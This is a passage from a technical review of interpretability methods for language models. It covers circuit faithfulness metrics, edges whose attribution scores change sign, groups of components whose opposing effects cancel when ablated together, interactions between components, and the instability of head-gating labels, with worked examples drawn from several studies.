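A CPR of 2.13 means that, at some sizes, the circuits' logit difference in favor of the right answer is more than twice the full model's. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) identify two flaws that make such scores hard to interpret. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high faithfulness at one size can make up for a low one at another. CPR also measures circuit size on a linear scale, so half of its weight falls on circuits with more than 50 percent of the model. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from this half alone.

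The paper's own method trains a score for each component. Each training step picks a random circuit size, sets the lower-ranked components to their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. The method leads the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Because training maximizes the logit difference, it favours circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's.

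*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) summed 1 − CMD over twelve pairings of model and task, where a lower CMD means the circuit matches the model more closely. Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0 and the paper's own method scored 9.1, which imply average CMDs of about 0.92 and 0.24. Mueller and colleagues' random rankings of edges had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so Matryoshka attribution, the leader on CPR, may be worse than chance at matching the model, although its circuits here consisted of whole nodes rather than edges.

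Both groups propose alternative metrics that give more weight to small circuits. Arora and colleagues use compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the circuit recognition score (CRS), which also uses a logarithmic size scale and counts any faithfulness above 1 as 1. In one comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, one family of circuits failed at sizes below about 1 percent of the model and then overshot a faithfulness of 1, while another worked from the smallest sizes. The first family had a higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) but a lower CRS (0.59 against 0.76).

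Neither alternative gives a circuit credit for including opposing components. Omitting them carries no penalty under CRS once faithfulness reaches 1, or under compactness as long as the preferred answer stays the same.

### What faithfulness cannot show

A circuit can match the full model closely and still lack the opposing heads, as Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit did. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can also agree with the model on a single prompt while computing a very different function.

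*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also behaves more like the model on new prompts. It compared circuits of the same size that the same method had found in different runs. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit behaved less like the model on new prompts. Among those pairs in one setting, its held-out performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

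Taking an absolute value does not solve the problem either. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, looked for circuits that determine how useful a training example is. They ranked edges by absolute score and, to count helpful and harmful effects alike, modified CPR to

|T(circuit) − T(corrupted)| / |T(full) − T(corrupted)|

where T is the model's margin in favour of the right answer. If the margin is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the full model, a circuit with a margin of −2 gets a perfect score of 1, although it prefers the wrong answer. The formula also takes the absolute value only after the edges have combined, so a circuit with effects of +3 and −3 scores 0. It ignores the direction of the total effect without measuring the size of the individual effects.

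### Edges with unstable signs

Both rankings rely on scores that vary with the choice of prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, and for 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They excluded only edges with average scores below one millionth, so many of the edges that changed sign may have been too weak to matter. The sign changes may be noise, or the edges may really help on some prompts and hurt on others.

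They tried three remedies:

- A sign filter resamples the training prompts ten times and keeps an edge only if a 95 percent confidence interval for its score lies clearly on one side of zero.
- A ratio rule fills a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest by absolute score. This prevents an absolute ranking from selecting too many negative edges.
- Integer linear programming searches for the connected circuit with the highest total score, in place of the usual greedy procedure, which works backwards from the output one edge at a time.

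The table shows the effects of the filter and the ratio rule, each used alone, on the benchmark's validation prompts.

| Model and task | CPR, greedy | CPR, sign filter | CMD, greedy | CMD, sign filter | CMD, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
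| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 |

The sign filter raised CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, severely in both Qwen-2.5 cases. CMD likely worsened because the filter removes edges permanently, so even the largest circuits lack connections that the full model uses. Edges with uncertain signs are poor choices for a circuit meant to raise performance, but a circuit meant to reproduce the model should still include them.

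The filter is also less strict than it appears because Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of scores across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. That spread already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so with ten resamples the division makes the interval about three times too narrow.

The ratio rule improved CMD in only three of the six cases, and the best ratio differed between models and tasks. On the test prompts, combining it with integer programming improved CMD in four cases, but never by more than 0.003. Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores that were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the main problem is the scores.

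Combining all three remedies lowered CMD on hidden test prompts from 0.03 to 0.02 for GPT-2 on the indirect object task, but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

### Scoring components in sets

All these scores measure one component at a time, so self-repair can distort them before the components are ranked. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together. It draws sets at random, measures how much of the behaviour each patch removes, and makes the heads in the most effective sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large and shrink during training. The method can also hold some later heads at their original values so they cannot compensate.

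Holding later heads fixed corrected a misleading result in GPT-2 small. When the researchers patched the name movers and their backups separately, the backups seemed more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. When they held later heads fixed in some of the runs, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. But holding all the eligible later heads fixed made JuntaLearner's circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

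Their experiments also directly compare signed and absolute rankings, with results averaged over fifteen model-task pairs. The removal score measures how much of the behaviour disappears after patching the circuit itself. Both columns use CRS, and higher is better.

| Ranking of heads | Faithfulness, signed | Faithfulness, absolute | Removal, signed | Removal, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
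| EAP | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.65 for removal, almost the same as exact patching with signs. Choosing the best configuration for each task raised the scores to 0.61 and 0.67. Keeping the sign thus made a larger difference than accounting for interactions. But the signed rankings have a built-in advantage, because both scores count only effects in favour of the right answer.

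Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what makes a model succeed at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. A researcher who plans to switch off or amplify the selected components needs to know which ones help the model succeed, and so needs the signed ranking. A circuit chosen for its low CMD is meant to contain opposing components, so switching off or amplifying the whole circuit to control the behaviour would be a misuse of it.

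## What happens when a mixed group is switched off together

Switching off a circuit that contains opposing components removes pushes in both directions at once. If the components' effects add, the signed effect of removing a group G is the sum of its members' signed effects:

e_G = Σ e_i

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0, and a researcher selects four neurons with signed effects of +1.2, −0.9, +0.8 and −0.7.

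| Neurons removed | Signed effect | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 |
| All four | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| The promoting pair | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| The opposing pair | −1.6 | 4.6 |

The absolute values of the effects add up to a gross effect of 3.6, while the net effect is +0.4. The net-to-gross ratio is the absolute value of the net effect divided by the gross effect, here 0.11. This ratio is specific to this report and is not a standard measure. It is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel exactly. If the ratio is r, the effects with the same sign as the net effect make up (1 + r)/2 of the gross effect, or 56 percent here.

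A low ratio can arise without a finely balanced mechanism. If fifty components have effects of equal size and random sign, the ratio averages about 0.11, because the net effect grows only with the square root of the number of components. Fifty inert neurons also give a low ratio if noise scatters their measured effects around zero, so the ratio is informative only if the individual effects clearly exceed the noise.

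### Misreading the group's effect

Removing all four neurons lowers the logit difference by only 0.4, from 3.0 to 2.6, because the effects of the two pairs largely cancel. Removing just the promoting pair lowers it by 2.0, and removing just the opposing pair raises it by 1.6. A researcher who sees only the combined result may wrongly conclude that the group is irrelevant or that its influence is only 0.4.

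The result also depends on how many of the top-ranked neurons the researcher removes. Removing the four neurons in order of absolute size gives cumulative effects of +1.2, +0.3, +1.1 and +0.4, so removing two neurons has a smaller effect than removing one. If the neuron with an effect of −0.9 comes first, the cumulative effect is −0.9 after one removal and +0.3 after two. A reversal like this would explain why ablating ten neurons raised the refusal gap in some models while ablating fifty lowered it.

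*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) gives figures for both ends of a signed ranking. The researchers swapped names in a model's prompts and measured how often it followed a shortcut based on the names. They ranked all 448 attention heads by the effect of replacing each with its average output, then ablated ten heads at a time.

| Heads ablated | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Ten that most promote the shortcut | 66.9% |
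| Ten that most oppose it | 82.5% |
| Ten at random | 73.6% |

If these effects add, ablating both sets of ten heads together would leave the rate at about 74 percent, about the same as ablating ten random heads. The 95 percent intervals for the two selected sets each overlap the baseline's interval but not each other, so the evidence that the sets differ in effect is stronger than the evidence that either one changes the rate from baseline.

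### Heads that drive and resist hallucination

The clearest direct test of a mixed group concerns models that answer questions about images. If a user asks about the colour of an umbrella in a picture that contains no umbrella, the model may accept the false premise and name a colour. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for the attention heads behind this error in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their metric is the hallucination advantage:

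L = log p(hallucinated answer) − log p(factual answer)

They ran each model on a misleading question and on a neutral question about the same image. They then copied one head's activation from the neutral run into the misleading run. The head's score is the average drop in L over 256 examples:

score of head i = average of [L(misleading run) − L(misleading run with head i patched)]

This score is a signed effect, measured by patching heads instead of removing them. All five models had both heads with positive scores, which drive hallucination, and heads with negative scores, which resist it.

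To test these labels, Jiang and colleagues set groups of heads to zero while the models answered 500 held-out questions, and measured how often the answers followed the false premise.

| Heads set to zero | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Driving heads | Fell in all five models |
| Resisting heads | Rose in all five models |
| Thirty of each | Between the two, often near or above the baseline |
| Random heads, as many as in the driving group, averaged over five draws | Near the baseline |

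A researcher who had only removed these sixty heads together could have concluded that they had little to do with hallucination, or that on balance they prevented it.

Driving effects are stronger overall, but resisting effects are concentrated in fewer heads. This explains how removing equal numbers from the top of each list could leave hallucination unchanged or increase it. The positive (driving) scores summed to 1.51 times the negative (resisting) ones on average, which implies a net-to-gross ratio of about 0.2 for all heads together. However, the five strongest resisting heads held 27.2 percent of the resisting total, while the five strongest driving heads held 14.0 percent of the driving total. If the resisting total is 100, the driving total is 151, and the top five resisting heads contribute about 27, compared with about 21 for the top five driving heads. These figures are averages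 over five models, so the calculation is rough.

When Jiang and colleagues removed driving heads alone, they removed between 30 and 64, depending on the model. When they removed driving and resisting heads together, they included only 30 driving heads in every model, fewer than in the driving-only removal for three of the five models. In those three, part of the gap between the two conditions may therefore come from removing fewer driving heads rather than from also removing resisting heads.

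The selection of heads is also only moderately stable. Scoring heads separately on two halves of the examples produced top-thirty lists that overlapped by 80 percent on average for driving heads and 65 percent for resisting heads.

### An intervention that uses the split

Jiang and colleagues used the two groups to build MACI, which removes driving heads only when it detects a false premise. A probe uses the average activation of forty resisting heads, which MACI leaves untouched, to estimate whether the question conflicts with the image. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads to zero. The table compares MACI with removing the driving heads on every question. The accuracy figures are for questions without a false premise.

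| Model | Hallucination, baseline | Driving heads always removed | MACI | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 56.9% |

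MACI reduced hallucination in every model and kept most of the benefit gained by removing the heads on every question. Accuracy fell by less than two points in three models, but by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. The estimated loss depends partly on which language model judges the answers. With a second judge, LLaVA's loss shrank to 1.5 points, while Qwen3-VL's grew from 0.1 to 2.2. On another benchmark, without retraining, MACI lowered hallucination by 3 to 11 points.

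### A group whose effects cancel almost exactly

Jiang and colleagues clearly show the directions of the effects, but testing whether the effects cancel also requires their sizes. Wang (2026) reports these for three Pythia models in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. The models had to infer a hidden rule from four examples and label a new pair of numbers A or B. The rules involved either comparisons, such as whether the sum exceeds 7, or divisibility.

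Wang shortlisted heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and those with the largest absolute contributions. To find each head's sign, he changed the rule behind the examples and restored the head's original contribution. He called heads that moved the model back towards the right answer "writers" and heads that moved it further away "cancellers". Of 81 assignments across six model-task pairings, 54 were writers and 27 were cancellers, and every pairing had both.

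He then zero-ablated the groups on 500 new prompts for each pairing. The table gives signed effects on the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The ratio treats each group as a single component.

| Task and model | Writers | Cancellers | Both removed | Net-to-gross ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | +0.25 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Comparison, 1B | +0.56 | −0.16 | +0.43 | 0.55 |
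| Comparison, 1.4B | +0.32 | −0.15 | +0.13 | 0.36 |
| Divisibility, 410M | +0.39 | −0.16 | +0.14 | 0.41 |
| Divisibility, 1B | +0.99 | −0.21 | +0.78 | 0.66 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | +0.49 | −0.13 | +0.38 | 0.58 |

The effect of removing both groups was always within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects. In the first row, fourteen heads that matter individually have no measurable average effect together. The other rows show partial cancellation, which is harder to notice because the joint removal still has an effect.

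Even the zero in the first row depends on the metric and the intervention. Removing both groups raised accuracy from 54.6 to 57.6 percent, although the average log-probability difference stayed the same. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing both groups had an effect of +0.17.

Wang ranked heads by the absolute effect of replacing them with their averages and took the top twenty in each model. On the comparison task, the selected heads across the three models included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers. On the divisibility task, they included 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers. Ranking by absolute effect can therefore select a group whose heads mostly have effects in the same direction, but that direction differs between tasks.

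Ablating heads with opposite patching scores does not always produce visibly opposite results. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. Removing the heads that patching had identified as "promoting" switched 68 to 96 percent of answers to the colour in the picture. Removing the "suppressing" heads switched only 0.5 to 19 percent, and Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these heads are unnecessary. But they tested only questions the model already answered correctly, and counted only switches to the wrong answer. If removing the suppressing heads made the model more confident in the right answer, this count would not show it.

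### When effects do not add

The difference between the effect of removing two components together and the sum of their separate effects is their pairwise interaction:

I(i, j) = e_ij − e_i − e_j

If the interaction is zero, the effects add. If it is positive, removing both lowers the metric by more than the sum of their separate effects. The same formula works for two groups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching any group equals the sum of its single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of twelve components has 4,083 such terms, and testing every pair covers only 66 of them.

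Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons instead of estimating these terms one by one. The measurements show both that the neurons' individual effects roughly add up and how much of each group was necessary.

One of the two-step questions asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar. Yavuz patched twelve neurons with their activations from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba". The table summarizes the results for all two-step questions. The last two rows give the median fall in the model's preference for the right answer, divided by the original preference, so a value above 1 means the preference flipped.

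| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that all twelve neurons flipped | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other two-step questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

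Zeroing random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups transferred well to rephrasings, where the ranking of subsets by effect was almost unchanged (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98), but had little effect on other questions. However, zeroing the neurons selected for questions about capital cities weakened the answers to new capital questions by 24 percent, close to the 27 percent on the original ones. Each selected group contained between 15 and 306 minimal subsets, meaning subsets that achieved at least half of the group's full effect and contained no smaller subset that also did.

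A group can have several sufficient subsets without its neurons backing one another up. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 2 logits, and four neurons each contribute 1.1. Patching any two flips the answer, so the group has two non-overlapping sufficient pairs, even though the effects simply add. This fits Yavuz's finding that alternative sufficient subsets were common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where it preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, but only 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results.

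The subset results are also indirect evidence that these groups were not strongly mixed. In a mixed group, the promoting members alone have a larger effect than the whole group, so some subset might flip an answer that the whole group cannot. Yavuz found no such subset for any of the four questions that the full groups failed to flip. Mixed groups can be additive too, though, since the effects of Wang's writers and cancellers also roughly added up.

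### Cancellation or redundancy

Two components are redundant if either can replace the other, so removing one has little effect but removing both has a large one. If removing a group has almost no effect, its members may therefore cancel out, or components outside the group may compensate for their loss. It may also be that the opposing members act only on the output of the promoting members, so removing the promoting members also removes the opposing effect. Removing two sets of components separately and then together helps to distinguish these cases.

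| Sets removed | First set | Second set | Sum | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and cancellers, Pythia-410M | +0.25 | −0.29 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Name movers and backups, GPT-2 small | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.58 | +1.30 | +0.72 |
| Name movers and negative name movers, GPT-2 small | +0.30 | −2.27 | −1.97 | −0.14 | +1.83 |

The first row shows cancellation between two sizeable effects of opposite sign, with almost no interaction. The second row, from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), shows redundancy, since removing both sets together does more than twice as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

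The third row comes from *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026). Removing both sets of heads has almost no effect, even though the name movers' separate effect of +0.30 is far too small to cancel the negative heads' −2.27. Removing the negative heads matters much less once the name movers are gone, as copy suppression predicts. The net-to-gross ratio calculated from the separate effects is 0.76, which wrongly suggests that removing both sets would raise the logit difference substantially. The ratio predicts the result of a joint removal only if the interactions are small.

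Erramilli also tested how much interactions matter for predicting the effects of new ablations. He ablated 239 combinations of the name movers, backups and negative name movers, and fitted models to some of the combinations to predict the rest. A model with only additive effects explained 75 percent of the variation. Adding a term for the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89 percent, while a term for name movers and backups raised it only to 77 percent. In a separate test on refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98 percent, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it. Additivity is therefore worth testing for each group and behaviour, using combinations held out when estimating the effects.

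Interactions also make it harder to interpret an effect that shrinks as a group grows. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, yet patching the other 118 alone lowered it by 1.44. Those 118 heads therefore promote the right answer in the intact model and oppose it only when the circuit is disabled. Assuming that effects add would wrongly suggest that they oppose it in the intact model too. In Tiwari and colleagues' cumulative ablation, ablating the last 30 latents undid most of the effect of ablating the first 96, but those 30 might likewise have little or no opposing effect in the intact model.

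A near-zero interaction is not conclusive either, because redundancy and synergy can cancel out. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) separates the two, with synergy meaning an effect that two heads produce only in combination. On the indirect object task, one pairing of head types was almost purely synergistic and another almost purely redundant. Two of the three name movers, heads 9.9 and 10.0, showed almost no effect when tested alone but had substantial synergy with other heads.

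If removing any subset of a group has little effect, the group may be inert or it may have a backup outside it. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish these cases, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the group first and then ablate each outside component in turn. A component is a candidate backup if ablating it has a larger effect than it did in the intact model.

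With the three name movers removed, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best attribution score from the intact model. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers did almost as well, at 93 percent, but this correlation does not show whether a head's effect grows after the removal. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that changed the output by a similar amount, their score's accuracy fell to about 40 percent, below chance. The score therefore identifies backups for the particular heads removed, rather than heads that react to any damage. Because it squares the changes in the logits, it cannot show whether a newly important head supports or opposes the answer. To find that out, researchers need to measure the signed effect of each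 outside head with the group already removed.

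## Components whose effect changes direction

The direct effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small changes sign when the name movers are gone, so "opposing" describes this head only while they are present. More generally, a component's signed effect depends on four things:

e_i(m, D, r, S) = average over prompts x in D of [m(x, S) − m(x, S with i replaced by r)]

Here m is the metric, D is the set of prompts, r is the value that replaces the component's activation, and S is the state of the rest of the model. A claim about a component's sign must specify all four. For example, "Head 8.9 in Pythia-160M promotes the right answer" is shorthand for Dahiya and Blondin's finding that replacing the head's output with its average (r) lowers the logit difference (m) on indirect object sentences (D) when all other heads are intact (S). Changing the metric can reverse the sign by definition, but how often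 the sign changes with the other three is an empirical question.

### A gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, score all of a model's attention heads together instead of removing them one at a time from an intact model. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 (the same as zero ablation) and 1 (no change). They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates to raise the probability the model gives the right text.

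Training should open the gates of helpful heads and close those of harmful ones. If a head makes no difference, however, its gate can end up anywhere, so an open gate does not prove that the head helps. To resolve this, Nam and colleagues add a weak pressure on the gates:

loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G_h)

The first sum runs over examples with prompt x and target text y, and the second over heads h. The function σ⁻¹ rises with the gate, so a positive λ favours open gates and a negative λ favours closed ones. The researchers limit the size of this pressure so that it moves only gates that hardly affect the task. They train the gates in three steps:

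1. They fit the gates with λ = 0 to get a common starting point.
2. From there, they fit them with a positive λ. The result is G⁺, the gates under pressure to keep heads.
3. From the same starting point, they fit them with a negative λ. The result is G⁻, the gates under pressure to remove heads.

The two sets of gates determine each head's label:

| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 | G⁻ |
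| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A facilitating head stays on despite pressure to remove it, and an interfering head stays off despite pressure to keep it. One passage in the paper gives the irrelevance score as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which is probably a mistake because this score would be close to 0 for irrelevant heads.

The method needs only one number per head and no contrasting prompts, so it also works on long targets such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To check the labels, they started from the gates in G⁺ and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. The log-probability of the target text fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering heads, and barely changed for irrelevant heads.

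### Ten fits of the same model

The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each model and task. The table shows the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 for each label on syntax and mathematics problems. "3B-I" is the version of the 3B model trained to follow instructions.

| Task and model | Facilitating in all ten fits | Interfering in all ten | Facilitating at least once | Interfering at least once | Both labels, minimum |
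|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, 1B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 29.3 |
| Syntax, 3B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 67.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 |
| Syntax, 3B-I | 0.7 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 56.1 | 28.9 |
| Syntax, 8B | 1.4 | 0.0 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Maths, 1B | 38.3 | 0.4 | 81.1 | 26.0 | 7.1 |
| Maths, 3B | 24.6 | 1.3 | 75.1 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Maths, 3B-I | 18.3 | 0.1 | 74.4 | 47.2 | 21.6 |
| Maths, 8B | 25.3 | 1.0 | 75.0 | 21.2 | 0 |

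The last column follows from the two before it. In the 1B model on syntax, 72.1 and 57.2 add up to 129.3 percent, so at least 29.3 percent of heads, and at most 57.2 percent, must have received both labels. A head can receive both labels in a single fit only if its gate is more open under pressure to remove heads than under pressure to keep them. Nam and colleagues say this is rare, so most of these heads must have changed label between fits.

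In a typical fit, 25.6 percent of heads were facilitating on syntax. If that share were chosen at random in each fit, about 95 percent of heads would be facilitating in at least one of the ten fits and almost none in all ten. If the labels never changed, both figures would be 25.6 percent. The actual figures were about 70 percent and 1 percent, so the labels are somewhat consistent across fits but far from fixed.

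Mathematics gave steadier results. A typical fit labelled 52.6 percent of heads as facilitating, and between 18 and 38 percent of heads had this label in all ten fits. The interfering label was still unstable. In the 1B model, 26 percent of heads had it in at least one fit, but only 0.4 percent had it in all ten. A single fit is therefore weak evidence that a particular head opposes a task.

### Why the labels change between fits

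Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can facilitate or interfere depending on which other heads are active. Alternatively, the training problem may have several equally good solutions, with the random seed determining which one the fit reaches.

Backup heads would explain some of the changes. If two heads can do the same job, pressure to remove heads may close the gate on either one, so a head could be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in the next. But this does not explain how a helpful head becomes harmful.

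For example, suppose the loss is lowest when the right answer's logit is 2 above the wrong answer's, because a larger gap would make the model overconfident. Heads A and B each add 2 to the gap, so with both gates open it is 4. A fit can correct this by closing either gate, and whichever head's gate it closes is labeled interfering while the other is labeled facilitating. Yet the two heads have the same effect in the intact model. Each always increases the logit difference in favor of the right answer, but its effect on the loss depends on whether the other head is already active.

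Both explanations are correct in this example. There are two equally good solutions, and a head's effect on the loss depends on the other head. But the changing labels are not evidence that a head's effect is unstable in the intact model, because the intact model has only one configuration, with every gate open. The paper's check also used the fitted gates, so it supports the labels only in that setting. A more direct test would take two fits that label a head differently and measure the head's effect under each fit's gates.

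Nam and colleagues recommend running several fits. When they compared their labels with heads identified by patching, they used each head's highest facilitation score across ten or twenty fits. This is a reasonable way to find heads that can help, but it hides the fits in which the same head did not. The instability also matters for later uses of the method, such as *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same three labels to correct overconfident errors.

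The rest of the model also changes during training. Dahiya and Blondin wrote 34 varied indirect object prompts and intervened at the second mention of the repeated name in Pythia-160M. The intervention raised the logit difference by 0.88 early in training but lowered it by 2.15 in the fully trained model. The sign of an effect measured in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for another.

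### Effects that cancel across prompts

Most signed effects are averages over many prompts, and an average near zero can conceal large effects in both directions. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio. For one component with effect e(x) on prompt x, it is

1 − |Σ e(x)| / Σ |e(x)|

This is one minus the net-to-gross ratio, calculated over prompts for a single component instead of over the components in a group. It is 0 if the effect has the same sign on every prompt and 1 if the effects cancel completely. The table shows three invented components.

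| Component | Effects on four prompts | Average | Average absolute effect | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.4, +0.6, +0.5 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | +0.5, −0.4, +0.6, −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| C | +0.05 on each | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The average alone does not distinguish B from C, and the average absolute effect does not distinguish A from B. Researchers need both averages, or the share of prompts on which the effect has each sign. Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation on indirect object prompts. A group can therefore have only positive average effects and still have mixed effects on individual prompts.

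Some of this variation may be noise, as with circuit edges whose scores change sign between samples of prompts. Controlled changes to a prompt are more informative. Mohapatra and Bassett (*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, 2026) gave models the same facts about which of three points had arrows between them, but varied the question. One version asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and the other asked whether an arrow led directly from A to C. They pushed the output of an early attention head up and down along a fixed direction and measured how later components responded.

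In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the early head's influence on the next selected head was −0.0145 for the path question and +0.0010 for the direct one. The sign changed, but the second value is so small that the influence mostly disappeared rather than reversed. The early head's influence on a third head more than doubled, from 0.0107 for the path question to 0.0238 for the direct one. These figures measure effects on other heads, so they do not show whether the early head's effect on the answer changed sign.

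*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a clearer reversal. The researchers steered models along a direction that, in simple contexts, made them answer "yes" to every question. At different points in a conversation, the same steering could have opposite effects on the answers. For questions about consciousness, however, its effect was similar with no prior context and after a full conversation. Testing a steering direction in one long conversation therefore does not establish the sign of its effect in others.

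### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component's effects can also cancel within a single prompt. Its total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components, and the two can have opposite signs.

Kramár and colleagues show that attribution patching can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the gradient may overestimate the size of the indirect effect. An 11 percent overestimate gives an estimated total of 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, which makes the neuron appear irrelevant. A 15 percent overestimate gives −0.35, which has the wrong sign.

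Their remedy, GradDrop, recalculates the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then divides the sum of the estimates' absolute values by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a model has twelve layers and the neuron's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (10 + 0.1) / 11, or about 0.92, which is large enough for the neuron to be noticed.

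The score no longer has a sign, so a researcher must still patch the neuron to find the direction of its effect. GradDrop also needs a backward pass for every layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues found three neurons in Pythia-12B for which GradDrop made the largest corrections. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. This fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

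The same arithmetic limits methods that examine only write directions. When a component's indirect effect opposes its direct effect and is larger, its total effect has the opposite sign from its direct effect.

### How consistent an SAE latent's effects are

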